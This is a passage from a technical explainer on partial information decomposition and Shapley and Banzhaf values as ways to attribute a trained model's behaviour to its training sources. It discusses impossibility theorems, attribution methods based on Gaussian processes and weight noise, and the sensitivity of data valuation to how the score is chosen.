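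Bob's report carries no information about Ann's coin, so the two reports share no information about it. Once the result of Ann's coin is fixed, her report adds nothing about whether Bob's coin matched it, so the reports share nothing about that either, and the redundancy is zero.

The calculation can instead start with whether the coins matched. Neither report alone gives any information about that, so the redundancy so far is zero. Once we know whether they matched, Bob's report reveals Ann's result as well as her own does, because her result is the same as his if the coins matched and the opposite if they didn't. Each report then carries the full bit, and together they carry only one, so with non-negative atoms R must be at least 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

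| Order | First part | Second part | Total redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's coin, then the match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The match, then Ann's coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both rows describe the same two facts. Re-encoding invariance requires them to have the same redundancy, which is impossible.

Liardi and colleagues, who independently proved a closely related result, explain that the problem arises because redundancy depends on how the sources relate to each other, and learning part of the target can change that relation. For example, two independent reports become perfect copies of each other once we learn that the coins matched. Mutual information doesn't have this problem because it involves only one source, or one group treated as a single source.

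The proof also works with much weaker assumptions. In place of full re-encoding invariance, it needs only the rule that listing the target's parts in a different order makes no difference. In place of non-negative atoms, it needs two rules:

- A source with no information about the target shares none with another source.
- If two sources each determine the target completely, they share all the information about it.

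Both are hard to deny. Ince's measure satisfies them and allows negative atoms, so it must violate the chain rule. Allowing negative atoms is therefore not enough to preserve the chain rule.

Any two of the three original requirements are compatible, however. To show this for non-negative atoms and the chain rule, Matthias and colleagues built a measure that applies Williams and Beer's I_min to the parts of the target one at a time, in the order listed. For the target above it gives:

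| Order | R | U_A | U_B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's coin, then the match | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The match, then Ann's coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Whether Ann has one bit of unique information or none depends on which fact someone wrote down first. A well-defined contribution should not depend on such an arbitrary choice.

Finn and Lizier had already used the same coins and target to prove a similar theorem, but they also assumed the identity property and thought it caused the difficulty. Matthias and colleagues showed that non-negative atoms and the chain rule together imply the identity property for any two sources.

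### Changing how the atoms add up

Another possible repair keeps the atoms but changes the rule for combining them. Rauh's example has three one-bit atoms and a two-bit total, so perhaps the total should not be a plain sum. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, found a rule that works when the target consists of the three sources themselves. In their scheme, the atoms {A}{BC}, {B}{AC} and {C}{AB} are always equal, and the total leaves out one of them. For Rauh's example this gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits, the correct total.

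They also proved that no such rule works for every target. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol play the coin game three times. The new target is Ann's report from the first round, Bob's from the second and Carol's from the third. These reports are independent, so the total is three bits. You can get each bit from one person alone and also from the other two together. The atoms {A}{BC}, {B}{AC} and {C}{AB} are therefore one bit each, and the rest are zero.

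According to the proof, these are the same atoms as in Rauh's example, where the total is two bits. If so, no formula that uses only the atoms can give the right total in both cases. The 2025 version of the theorem rules out every sum over a fixed selection of atoms, and Lyu and colleagues extended it in 2026 to every function of the atoms.

The inconsistency requires three sources. The abstract of the 2026 paper gives the number as *more than* three, but the theorem and its proof concern exactly three. The 2025 abstract refers to four or more variables, which fits if the target counts as one of them.

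The theorem also assumes, without saying so, that the atoms are non-negative. Liardi and colleagues noticed that a related lemma by Lyu and colleagues needs the same assumption. If negative atoms are allowed, Rauh's example has an extra atom of −1 bit that the three-round game lacks. The two sets of atoms are then different, and the ordinary sum gives the right total for both. The theorem therefore shows that if we require both independent identity and non-negative atoms, changing how the atoms are combined into a total cannot make the lattice consistent. It does not show that every decomposition based on the lattice is inconsistent.

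### What to give up

Existing measures already make different sacrifices. All those in the table have re-encoding invariance.

| Measure | Non-negative atoms | Independent identity | Target chain rule | Covers three or more sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | yes | no | no | yes |
| BROJA | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ince | no | yes | no | yes |
| Finn and Lizier | no | no | yes | yes |
| Shared exclusions | no | no | yes | yes |

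The last measure, which Makkeh and two colleagues proposed in 2021, is the best reason to accept negative atoms. It defines redundancy as the information in what both observers know. Suppose both coins landed heads and the target is whether they matched. Ann knows that her coin landed heads, and Bob knows that his did. Both therefore know that at least one of the two coins landed heads. This rules out two tails and leaves three equally likely outcomes, only one of which is a match. Their shared knowledge is misleading because it lowers the probability of a match from 1/2 to 1/3 when the coins did match, so R is log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits.

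Ann's report alone leaves the probability of a match at 1/2, so what she knows beyond the shared part must raise it from 1/3 back to 1/2. The measure counts this as 0.585 bits of unique information. Bob's unique information is the same, and the synergy is 0.415 bits. The calculation is coherent, and the negative number has a clear meaning. But the measure is less attractive as a way of assigning credit, because it gives Ann and Bob positive unique contributions to a question that neither has any information about alone.

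The same reasoning motivates rejecting the identity property. If the target is the pair of results and both coins landed heads, the shared knowledge raises the probability of the right answer from 1/4 to 1/3, so the independent reports have 0.415 bits of redundancy. Matthias and colleagues conclude that the identity property suits only some conceptions of redundancy and should not be a universal requirement. That seems right, because the property's appeal rests mostly on one example.

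Most measures give up the chain rule instead, so nobody can use them to analyse a complicated target piece by piece and then add up the results. Under BROJA, for example, the two inputs of the AND gate from the previous section have 0.311 bits of redundancy about the output and no unique information. Rauh and colleagues point out that if the target also includes the inputs themselves, each input has one unique bit. Oddly, the redundancy then disappears, even though the target still includes the output.

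Fewer people reject re-encoding invariance. Daniel Chicharro argues that redundancy should depend on what the target is made of, so that a pair of coin results is different from a single variable with four values. Liardi and colleagues take his argument seriously, because the intuition behind independent identity comes from picturing how the target was put together, and relabelling erases that information. Matthias and colleagues consider the invariance the least negotiable requirement. It does seem essential for assigning credit, unless there is a principled way to decide which description of the target is the real one.

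The most radical reply is to abandon the lattice. Kolchinsky defines redundancy separately from *union information*, the information available from at least one of the sources, and does not require the atoms to add up to the total. Lyu and colleagues define unique and synergistic information for many sources without calculating the other atoms. Matthias and colleagues object to abandoning the sums because, if R and U_A do not add up to A's information, at least one of them is misnamed. This is a strong objection to calling the result a decomposition, but a weaker one if all we want is a measure of unique information.

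### Choosing a measure by its use

Liardi and colleagues advise researchers to start from the application. Someone studying how two parts of a system evolve might expect independent parts to have unique information about their joint future, which favours independent identity. If the atoms are to represent information that people can transmit or use, they should be non-negative. With small or noisy samples, a measure should be continuous, so that a slight error in the estimated probabilities cannot make the atoms jump.

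The theorems rule out any measure that has all the properties in question for every possible set of variables, but a measure could still suit one of these purposes. Matthias and colleagues note that some measure might still have all the properties within a restricted class, and that their proofs do not rule out measures designed only for continuous variables. They also mention neural networks whose individual neurons learn by maximising PID quantities, and these networks learn well whether or not names like "redundancy" fit those quantities.

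Liardi and colleagues used an automated theorem prover to find the largest sets of properties that no known result rules out for two sources. If Williams and Beer's basic requirements hold, only one of the 20 properties, the chain rule, has to be dropped. No existing measure has all the others, so they suspect that some contradictions remain undiscovered.

Requirements can also single out one measure. *Reconsidering unique information* restates a theorem of this kind for two sources and non-negative atoms, with two further conditions:

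- Unique information depends only on how each source separately relates to the target.
- Those separate relations never prove that synergy is present, so some joint distribution with the same relations has none.

BROJA is the only measure that meets both conditions. Someone who accepts them despite the example of Ann and Bob taking turns therefore has exactly one answer for any two sources.

BROJA can be applied to more than two sources by grouping all the sources other than A together. Rauh and colleagues proved that A's unique information then behaves sensibly, in that it never increases when another source is added to the comparison and never decreases when data is added to A. In the game with Carol, Ann has one unique bit compared with Bob alone and none compared with Bob and Carol together.

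## How can information measures be applied to a fixed training set?

A training set is a single fixed collection of text, whereas Ann's report could have been heads or tails. In information theory, something that can take only one value has zero entropy, so it carries zero bits of information about any target. If mutual information were applied literally, the contribution of every training source would therefore be zero.

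Comparing trained models leads to the opposite problem. If a developer fixes the starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the order of the data, training on the same sources normally gives the same final weights, so their probability distribution is a single point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are, is infinite between two different points. Deleting one sentence would then count as an infinite change if it altered any weight.

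Applying information measures to a fixed training set requires choosing what varies. The main options are to include sources at random, to treat the learned function or the data as uncertain, and to add noise to the trained weights.

### Including sources at random

Separate fair coin tosses can decide whether each of two sources, A and B, is included in training. Each source's inclusion and the resulting model's behaviour are then random variables, so PID applies directly. For a behaviour that either appears or doesn't, the sources are duplicates if either is enough to produce it, and the behaviour follows an OR rule. If it needs both, the sources are complements and the behaviour follows an AND rule.

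| A | B | Behaviour under OR | Behaviour under AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| out | out | absent | absent |
| in | out | present | absent |
| out | in | present | absent |
| in | in | present | present |

Under OR, the behaviour appears in three of the four equally likely cases, so its uncertainty is 0.811 bits. If A is included, the behaviour is certain, and if not, it depends on B's coin flip, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty once A's status is known is therefore half a bit, so knowing whether A is included gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the behaviour. Knowing whether B is included gives the same amount, and knowing both gives the full 0.811 bits.

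The AND rule is the AND gate from earlier, so the figures are again 0.311 bits for each source and 0.811 bits for the pair.

Under OR, the behaviour is absent exactly when A and B are both out. Swapping "in" with "out" and "present" with "absent" turns that sentence into the AND rule, and because the coins are fair, the swap leaves the probabilities unchanged. Any PID that is unaffected by such relabelling (re-encoding invariance) must therefore give duplicates and complements identical atoms. All 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues reviewed have this property.

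Choosing a different measure doesn't distinguish AND from OR, because any redundancy value chosen for AND also applies to OR. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, consider both ends of the possible range for AND defensible. The original values of v do distinguish the two cases, since the train-alone effects are large for duplicates and zero for complements. Mutual information loses this distinction because it measures how well inclusion predicts the behaviour, regardless of direction, so a source that always produces a behaviour and one that always prevents it each carry one bit.

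The running example, with scores of 0, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50, shows two further distortions. The four scores are all different, so if the target is the exact score, we can tell from it how both coins landed, and the problem reduces to the two-bit copy. A's atoms would also be the same if its train-alone effect were 0.01 instead of 0.40.

The target could instead be a single answer from the model, with the score as the probability that the answer is misaligned. A's inclusion then gives 0.080 bits of information about the answer, B's gives 0.035, and the two together give 0.168. Synergy therefore exceeds redundancy by 0.053 bits, even though the two sources' effects on the score overlap. Van Santen and colleagues show that synergy is always at least as large as redundancy when two sources are statistically independent. Separate coins are independent even if the datasets are exact copies, so this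 use of PID can never show net redundancy between datasets.

Unfair coins do distinguish OR from AND, but the result depends on the inclusion rate, the probability of including each source. At a rate of 90%, the pair carries 0.081 bits under OR and 0.701 bits under AND. At 10%, these figures are swapped.

Another option is to consider only the outcome that occurred, in which both sources were in the training set and the behaviour appeared. Finn and Lizier's pointwise measure gives 0.415 bits under OR, all of it redundant, and one bit of redundancy and one of synergy under AND. So a pointwise measure can distinguish the two cases. But it still gives one bit of redundancy between complements, and the amounts depend on the probability of outcomes that nobody observed.

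The three PID equations can also be applied directly to v(S), without coins. One way is to borrow a definition from Hi-Fi, a method for ranking input features that Van Santen and colleagues analyse. Hi-Fi defines a variable's unique part as the smallest contribution it makes, whichever other variables are already present. In the running example, A adds 0.40 alone and 0.20 alongside B, so its unique part would be 0.20. B's would be 0.10, the redundancy 0.20 and the synergy zero. Duplicates would be all redundancy and complements all synergy, as they should be.

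Hi-Fi requires the assumption that two sources never have both redundancy and synergy. Van Santen and colleagues give an example in which two sources share one bit and supply a second bit only in combination. Hi-Fi gives a value of zero for both redundancy and synergy in this example, while every other measure in their comparison gives one bit for each.

### Uncertainty about the learned function

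Coins require many training runs. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, avoid these by treating the model's output for one query as uncertain. Their approach is Bayesian: it begins with a prior, a probability distribution that represents uncertainty before any data arrives, and each training example narrows it. If f is the output for the query and H is entropy, a source A gets two scores:

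- information loss = H(f | all data except A) − H(f | all data)
- information gain = H(f) − H(f | A)

Information loss is a leave-out effect and information gain is a train-alone effect, but both measure a change in uncertainty about f rather than in the behaviour score. In PID terms, the loss is A's unique information plus synergy, and the gain is A's unique information plus redundancy.

A trained network gives one definite output for each query, so its own entropies are useless here. Tailor and colleagues replace it with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs for any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The trained network determines how closely two outputs are related. They are closely related if the same small changes to the weights would move both. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, so both scores reduce to simple ratios:

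- information loss = ½ log( variance without A / variance with all data )
- information gain = ½ log( variance with no data / variance with A only )

The variances depend on how much noise the surrogate assumes in each training label. Suppose that the training set consists of two copies of an example with the same input as the query, and that f has a variance of 1 before training. The formulas give:

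| Noise variance | Gain from one copy (bits) | Loss from removing one copy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.0072 | 0.0071 |

With little noise, one copy settles most of the question, so the gain is much larger than the loss. The loss isn't zero, because the surrogate treats a second copy as a fresh measurement with its own error. With a lot of noise, the two scores almost agree. Tailor and colleagues prove that this is general: as the noise variance σ² grows, both approach

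Σ k(x, q)² / ( 2 k(q, q) σ² )

where the sum is over the examples x in A, q is the query, and k is the covariance between two outputs. This is useful because information gain is much cheaper to calculate, as it doesn't involve the rest of the training set. But each example has its own term in the sum and there are no terms for pairs. The scores agree because the net overlap between examples has become negligible, so the agreement doesn't help to divide credit when sources do overlap.

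The table also shows that the number of bits depends heavily on the assumed noise. Tailor and colleagues try noise levels from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶ and keep the one that works best on held-out data. This is sensible for ranking examples, but it means the trained model doesn't determine how much information a source supplied.

They tested the scores on three tasks. In the first, they took test items that a network had classified correctly, removed the highest-scoring training examples of the same class, and retrained the network to see whether it now misclassified those items. With pictures of clothing, their methods caused more mistakes than any older method, however many examples they removed, but their lead was narrow on CIFAR-10. On a language task, an influence-function method did better than theirs when they removed only a few examples.

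In the second task, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images had a small black-and-white pattern added and were given wrong labels, which taught the network to misclassify images with the pattern. For each new image with the pattern, a method had to find the 50 altered training images from the same original class. Ranking by information loss put essentially all of them in the top 50, compared with 97% for information gain and 6% for the influence-function method. However, comparing the network's internal representations of the images found 98.5%, so a method may do well on this task mostly by finding similar images.

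The third task was to choose 500 of the 50,000 training images and train a new network on those alone. Selecting by information gain gave 35.3% accuracy, random selection 30.8% and the influence-function method 23.2%. The older methods did worse than random selection largely because they chose too many images from some classes, but information gain still did better after a correction for this. Information loss did much worse than information gain, which makes sense because the images whose removal does the most damage to a full training set need not be the best ones to train on alone.

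Checking every possible set of 500 images is impossible, so the method adds one example at a time. Tailor and colleagues say that this achieves at least 63% of the best possible information gain, because an example never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. But some examples do add more to a larger set, and the guarantee does not cover those cases. Suppose one example reveals the sum of f and an unrelated quantity g, and another reveals only g. The second carries no information about f by itself, but it becomes useful once the first is in the set. Complements of this kind are common. Van Santen and colleagues found more synergy than redundancy in 62% of randomly drawn Gaussian cases with two sources.

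The method is also limited as an account of behaviour because, for a given trained network, the variances depend on the training inputs but not on their labels, and the scores have no sign. A high score means that an example made the output more certain, whether it pushed the model towards or away from misaligned answers.

The surrogate does at least provide random variables, so a PID could be applied to it. The result would again depend on the measure. However, in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014), Barrett showed that many measures, including BROJA, reduce to the minimum-mutual-information rule, and so become identical, when all the variables are Gaussian and the target is a single number.

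Two independent observations whose correlations with the query's output are 0.6 and 0.4 carry 0.322 and 0.126 bits about it, respectively. Van Santen and colleagues' formulas give the weaker observation zero unique information under BROJA, 0.083 bits under the dependency-constraint measure and the full 0.126 bits under Hi-Fi.

A prior can also cover the data. *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* treats a dataset and the test data as random draws that both depend on unknown true parameters. It values the dataset by the mutual information between the two, which it estimates by training Bayesian models. Ordinary test scores can reward a developer for making the training data resemble the test data, and this method is meant to address that problem. However, it measures how much a dataset reveals about the world, not what a particular model learned from it. It also values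 the dataset as a whole, without separating unique from shared information.

### Noise in the weights

*Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information* (Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues, 2021) defines the "unique information" of a training example as the information that the final weights carry about it, for someone who already knows all the other examples. Calculating this exactly would require retraining with many possible replacements for the example. The paper instead uses an upper bound, the KL divergence between the distributions of final weights from training with and without the example. This bound can be loose. In a test with 80 data points, it was about 3.0, while the true value was about 1.3.

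Ordinary training gives one set of weights rather than a distribution, so this bound would be infinite. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the weights in the calculation. For deterministic training, the result is

smooth sample information = ½ (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ)

where w is the list of weights after training on everything, w₋ᵢ is the list after training without example i, and Σ is the covariance of the noise. For a network with a single weight, this is the squared change in the weight divided by twice the noise variance. If removing the example changes the weight by 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the answer is 0.5 nats, or about 0.72 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it is a hundred times larger.

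The noise level is partly a matter of choice. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest two principled options for Σ, one based on how strongly each weight affects the predictions and one based on the random variation in training. These can rank examples differently. A second version of the measure compares predictions instead of weights:

functional sample information = average of ( change in prediction )² / ( 2σ² )

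Here the noise variance σ² rescales every score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Both formulas compare a model trained on the full training set with a model trained on all but one example. They approximate I(A; W | B), where A is that example, B is the rest of the data and W is the weights. Under PID, this equals A's unique information plus synergy.

Suppose A and B each contain one random bit, and the network's only weight records whether the two bits match. Anyone who knows B and the weight can work out A's bit, so A has one bit of "unique information" as Harutyunyan and colleagues define it. In a PID with non-negative atoms, however, A's unique information is zero and the whole bit is synergy, as in the matching-coins case.

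Overlap between examples affected the results of Harutyunyan and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits. Removing the lowest-scoring examples did little harm at first. When they removed many, the results were much better if they recalculated the scores after every 5%, because removing one of several similar examples makes the others less dispensable. Once they had removed more than 80% of the data this way, the model did worse than if they had removed the same number of *high*-scoring examples. The typical examples had low scores because each was replaceable, but the model needed some of them. Mislabelled examples tended to score highly, so an example with a lot of unique information isn't necessarily a good one. Harutyunyan and colleagues cite Williams and Beer and leave open how unique, common and synergistic information are related.

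Later work has made the choice of noise less arbitrary. In *Laplace Sample Information*, Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) calculate the noise's spread from the trained model. The less a change to a weight would affect the training loss, the wider the spread for that weight. In practice, they simplify the calculation by ignoring interactions between weights. They too describe the result as an approximation of an example's unique information, and it still compares training with the example to training without it.

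### Has anyone applied PID to training sources?

No published study appears to have used PID to divide credit for a model's behaviour between training sources. Liardi and colleagues list applications to artificial and biological neural networks, gene regulation, cellular automata and the labour market, but none to training data attribution.

Several studies come close to using partial information decomposition (PID) to measure a training source's contribution. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, study input features, such as the longitude and latitude of a house whose price a model has to predict. They consider full PID essentially inapplicable to real datasets because it has too many terms to estimate, and they define simpler measures of synergy and redundancy for each feature. *Towards Formalizing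 Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) applies PID to misleading patterns within a dataset. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) uses PID to analyse the fairness of a model that several clients train together on private data, rather than to measure each client's contribution.

The closest example is an audit of *unlearning*, in which a developer tries to make a trained model forget some of its data. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, pick a text at random and record the model's internal representation of it before and after unlearning. These two representations are the PID sources, and the target is whether the text belonged to the data the model was supposed to forget. Information unique to the original model counts as successfully unlearned,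 while redundant information counts as residual knowledge.

In one study, simple classifiers could still identify the supposedly forgotten texts from the model's representations after every major unlearning method tested. Models with more residual knowledge were also more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the data. These results need careful interpretation, because a classifier might recognise the forgotten texts by their subject matter, even in a model that had never trained on them.

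This design gets its randomness from the choice of text, so it doesn't need coins or noise in the weights. A similar experiment could compare sources by training one model on A and another on B, asking both a randomly chosen question, and using the correct answer as the target. A's unique information would be the information about the correct answer that A's model provides and B's model doesn't. But synergy would be what someone could work out only by consulting both models, which may be very different from what one model learns by training on A and B together.

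## Does the Shapley value give a single answer?

Unlike PID, the Shapley value has caught on as a way of dividing credit between training sources. Ghorbani and Zou proposed it for this purpose in 2019. Lloyd Shapley had devised it in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are training sources and the winnings are the behaviour score. Its main attraction is that it is provably the only formula that meets four simple requirements.

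### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value averages what a source adds over every order in which the sources could join the training set. In the running example, A adds 0.40 if it joins first but only 0.20 if B is already there. With two sources there are two orders, so A gets (0.40 + 0.20)/2 = 0.30 and B gets (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20. These add up to 0.50.

With n sources, the Shapley value of A is

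φ(A) = Σ [ v(S and A) − v(S) ] / ( n · C(n−1, |S|) )

The sum runs over every set S of the other sources, including the empty set. |S| is the number of sources in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Each size therefore gets the same total weight, 1/n, shared equally among the sets of that size. The order used for averaging is unrelated to the order in which a model reads its data, because each v(S) comes from ordinary training on the whole of S.

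Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, list the four requirements, or axioms:

- *Dummy player:* a source that adds the same amount to every set gets exactly that amount, so a source that never changes the score gets zero.
- *Symmetry:* two sources that always add the same amount as each other get equal credit.
- *Linearity:* if the score is a weighted sum of two other scores, so is the credit.
- *Efficiency:* the credits add up to v(all).

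The argument that only one formula satisfies all four axioms starts with a simple score for each group of sources, equal to 1 if the whole group is in the training set and 0 otherwise. The axioms determine how to divide each of these scores among the sources. Sources outside the group never change the score, so they get zero. Sources inside the group are interchangeable, so they get equal shares that add up to 1.

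Any v is a weighted sum of these simple scores. In the running example, the weights are 0.40 for the group {A}, 0.30 for {B} and −0.20 for {A, B}. They add up to 0.50, the score for training on both sources. By linearity, A gets 0.40 plus half of −0.20, which is 0.30, and B gets 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The same steps give each source exactly one value, however many sources there are.

This is a uniqueness result of the kind that PID lacks. The most important axiom here is symmetry, which divides the −0.20 equally. The split depends only on v, so it would be the same if A were ten documents and B ten million.

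### Where redundancy and synergy go

The three PID equations show what the Shapley value contains. With two sources, it is the average of the train-alone effect, R + U_A, and the leave-out effect, U_A + S:

φ(A) = U_A + (R + S)/2 = v(A) − (R − S)/2

The second form contains only v(A) and the net overlap, R − S, which the measured values determine. The choice of redundancy measure therefore makes no difference:

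| R | S | U_A | (R + S)/2 | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The Shapley value doesn't need the equation that PID lacks, because it splits the redundant and synergistic parts equally between the sources. For the same reason, it doesn't isolate the unique part. A's Shapley value of 0.30 is higher than U_A can be if the atoms are non-negative.

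A and B each get a Shapley value of 0.25 both when they are exact duplicates and when they are pure complements. Neither source has any unique information in either case. A developer who saw only the Shapley values could not tell whether deleting A would remove the whole behaviour or none of it.

With three sources, the split can be unequal. For example, suppose the atom {A}{BC} holds one bit, which A can supply alone but B and C can supply only together. A joins before B and C are both present in four of the six orders, so it gets two-thirds of the bit, and B and C get a sixth each. Each PID atom has fixed shares like these, so the Shapley value still mixes atoms by adding them in known proportions.

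### Giving credit to groups

*Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) applies the same idea to mutual information but keeps some of the synergy separate. The players are groups of sources: {A}, {B} and the pair {A, B}. A group can join only after all the smaller groups inside it, so the pair always comes last. When a group joins, a model of the variables is made to match the true relation between that group and the target, and is otherwise as random as possible. The group's credit is the information this adds, averaged over the permitted orders.

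| Case | A | B | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob report the same coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| They report different coins and the target is both results | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| They report different coins and the target is whether they match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND gate | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0 |

No term is negative, however many sources there are. In the game with Ann, Bob and Carol, where the PID atoms had to include a negative one, each person gets two-thirds of a bit. That theorem doesn't apply here because the method has no term for redundancy. But this also means that A and B each get half of the total whether they report the same coin or different ones, as the first two rows of the table show. Ay and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition does not distinguish these cases.

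They also prove that it has several attractive properties, including symmetry and a counterpart of the identity property, but note that with three or more sources, other ways of weighting the orders have the same properties. They justify weighting all orders equally with a 1992 theorem by Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern, which extends Shapley's axioms to games in which some players can join only after others. As with the ordinary Shapley value, the answer is unique because the axioms fix how to divide the sources' shared contribution, which is different from finding what each source contributes that the others don't.

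### If the credits need not add up

Efficiency is the most disputed of the four axioms. Wang and Jia argue against requiring it in machine learning because the score is often something like accuracy, which has no direct connection to money that must be paid out. They also argue that many users need only a ranking, for example to find and delete the worst examples.

Dropping efficiency leaves a family of measures called *semivalues*. Pradeep Dubey and two colleagues proved in 1981 that a measure satisfies the other three axioms exactly when it is a weighted average of what a source adds to each set of other sources, with weights that depend only on the size of the set. The leave-out effect is the semivalue that puts all the weight on the largest set, which contains every other source. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every set the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Medium-sized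 sets get most of the total weight because most sets are medium-sized.

Beta Shapley has two adjustable parameters, α and β. As Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, define it, the total weight on sets of s other sources is

C(n−1, s) · B(s + β, n − s − 1 + α) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard function in probability theory. Setting both parameters to 1 gives the Shapley value. A larger α favours small sets and a larger β favours large ones.

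The first three numeric columns below give the weights for ten sources. The last two show the results of applying each semivalue to the running example.

| Semivalue | Joining first | Joining after 4 or 5 others | Joining last | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 31% | 13% | 0.1% | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Shapley | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Banzhaf | 0.2% | 49% | 0.2% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
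| Beta Shapley (1, 4) | 0.1% | 13% | 31% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Leave-out effect | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

For two sources, if w is the weight on joining first, every semivalue has the form

U_A + wR + (1 − w)S

No choice of w removes both R and S, so no semivalue isolates the unique part in general. Depending on w, A's credit can be anything from the leave-out effect of 0.20 to the train-alone effect of 0.40.

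Efficiency seems worth keeping when the question is how much of the 0.50 was A's own. Without it, the credits may bear little relation to the behaviour they are supposed to explain. For example, if ten sources are exact copies, each one's Banzhaf value is 1/512 of the total effect, so together they account for only 2% of it.

### The case for Banzhaf

Wang and Jia recommend the Banzhaf value mainly because it copes better with the randomness of training. They trained a neural network on CIFAR-10 images and estimated the values of 20 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. If a method is reliable, the ranking of the images should be about the same each time. The average rank correlation between runs, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, was:

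- 0.001 for leave-out effects
- 0.038 for the Shapley value
- 0.856 for the Banzhaf value

They explain this with the idea of a *safety margin*, the smallest total error in the scores that could reverse the order of two sources that the true scores clearly distinguish. The Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any semivalue. Margins differ because a measure that relies heavily on a few subsets is vulnerable to errors in the scores of those subsets. By their formulas, the Banzhaf value's margin is 16 times the margin for leave-out effects with ten sources and 512 times with 20. For the Shapley value, the ratios are about six and 13. These ratios overstate the practical difference, because the total error covers every subset and so also grows rapidly with the number of sources.

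The Banzhaf value also takes less compute to estimate than the Shapley value. If a coin toss decides whether each source is included, A's Banzhaf value is the average score of the models trained with A minus the average score of those trained without it. Every trained model can therefore be used to estimate the value of every source.

In tests on 13 datasets, weighting the training examples by their Banzhaf values gave the best or joint best accuracy on 11. For finding mislabelled examples, Banzhaf values were best on six datasets, the Shapley value on three, Beta Shapley on three and leave-out effects on one.

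This is good evidence for using Banzhaf values to clean data on a limited budget, but it has less bearing on which semivalue gives the right credit. Even when v(S) is averaged over enough training runs to remove the noise and make every semivalue stable, different semivalues still assign different credit.

### The same model, different credits

The uniqueness theorem takes v as given. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue that in practice there is a lot of freedom in choosing v. They look at versions of v that would lead a developer to choose the same final model but would divide the credit differently.

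One choice is how to handle very small training sets. Suppose a company fits a linear regression with 100 variables to 1,000 customer records. The usual method does not work with fewer than 100 records, but the Shapley value gives 10% of its weight to sets that small. The analyst could switch to a different method for those sets or treat them as worthless, and neither choice affects the model the company uses. OpenDataVal, a widely used software package, ignores sets of fewer than five examples by default.

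In the running example, such a choice could change the credits from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.25 each. This would happen if someone decided that A and B were each too small to train on alone and set v(A) and v(B) to zero, even though v(all) would still be 0.50.

The Shapley value also depends on the scale chosen for the score. Mean squared error and its square root always rank models in the same order, but adding an example changes them by different amounts. In the running example, squaring the share of misaligned answers would raise A's share of the credit from 60% to 64%. For classifiers, another choice is how much weight to give false alarms relative to missed cases, which people often have to guess.

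Diehl and Wilson varied one of these choices at a time on three classification and two regression datasets, using simple models. They scaled the Shapley values so that the average example received 1. On a credit dataset, they varied the threshold below which a set counted as untrained, up to 10% of the data. The median example's highest and lowest values differed by about 5, and some examples' values differed by as much as 15. The total value of a randomly chosen 10% of the data could also rise or fall, so the individual changes did not always cancel out.

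Changes in rank were often large too, but they had less effect on which data a developer would discard. If a developer deleted the lowest-ranked 10% of examples, the choice of v determined whether they deleted or kept between 2% and 5% of examples. The percentage varied with the dataset and the type of choice.

Someone could exploit this to favour a particular contributor. For example, they could train the models once, store the average scores for each set size, and recalculate the payouts for every size threshold they wanted to try. Diehl and Wilson prove that for several kinds of choice, finding the most favourable v takes little more work than an ordinary valuation. The person could then answer any complaint by showing a defensible specification and a correct Shapley calculation.

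Banzhaf rankings were much more stable than Shapley rankings when the treatment of small sets changed, as the weights suggest. The two were about equally unstable under the other two types of change. Leave-out effects do not involve small sets, and their ranking is the same on any increasing scale, but their sizes change with the scale.

### Testing whether the choice matters

Tamine and colleagues independently found the same sensitivity and developed a way to measure it. They valued 100 training examples from each of eight datasets under different scores, keeping the learning method and the random samples fixed. They compared the values under accuracy with those under the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, and with those under log-loss, which penalises a model for being confident and wrong. The table gives rank correlations for five of the datasets, where 1 means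 the same order and −1 means the reverse.
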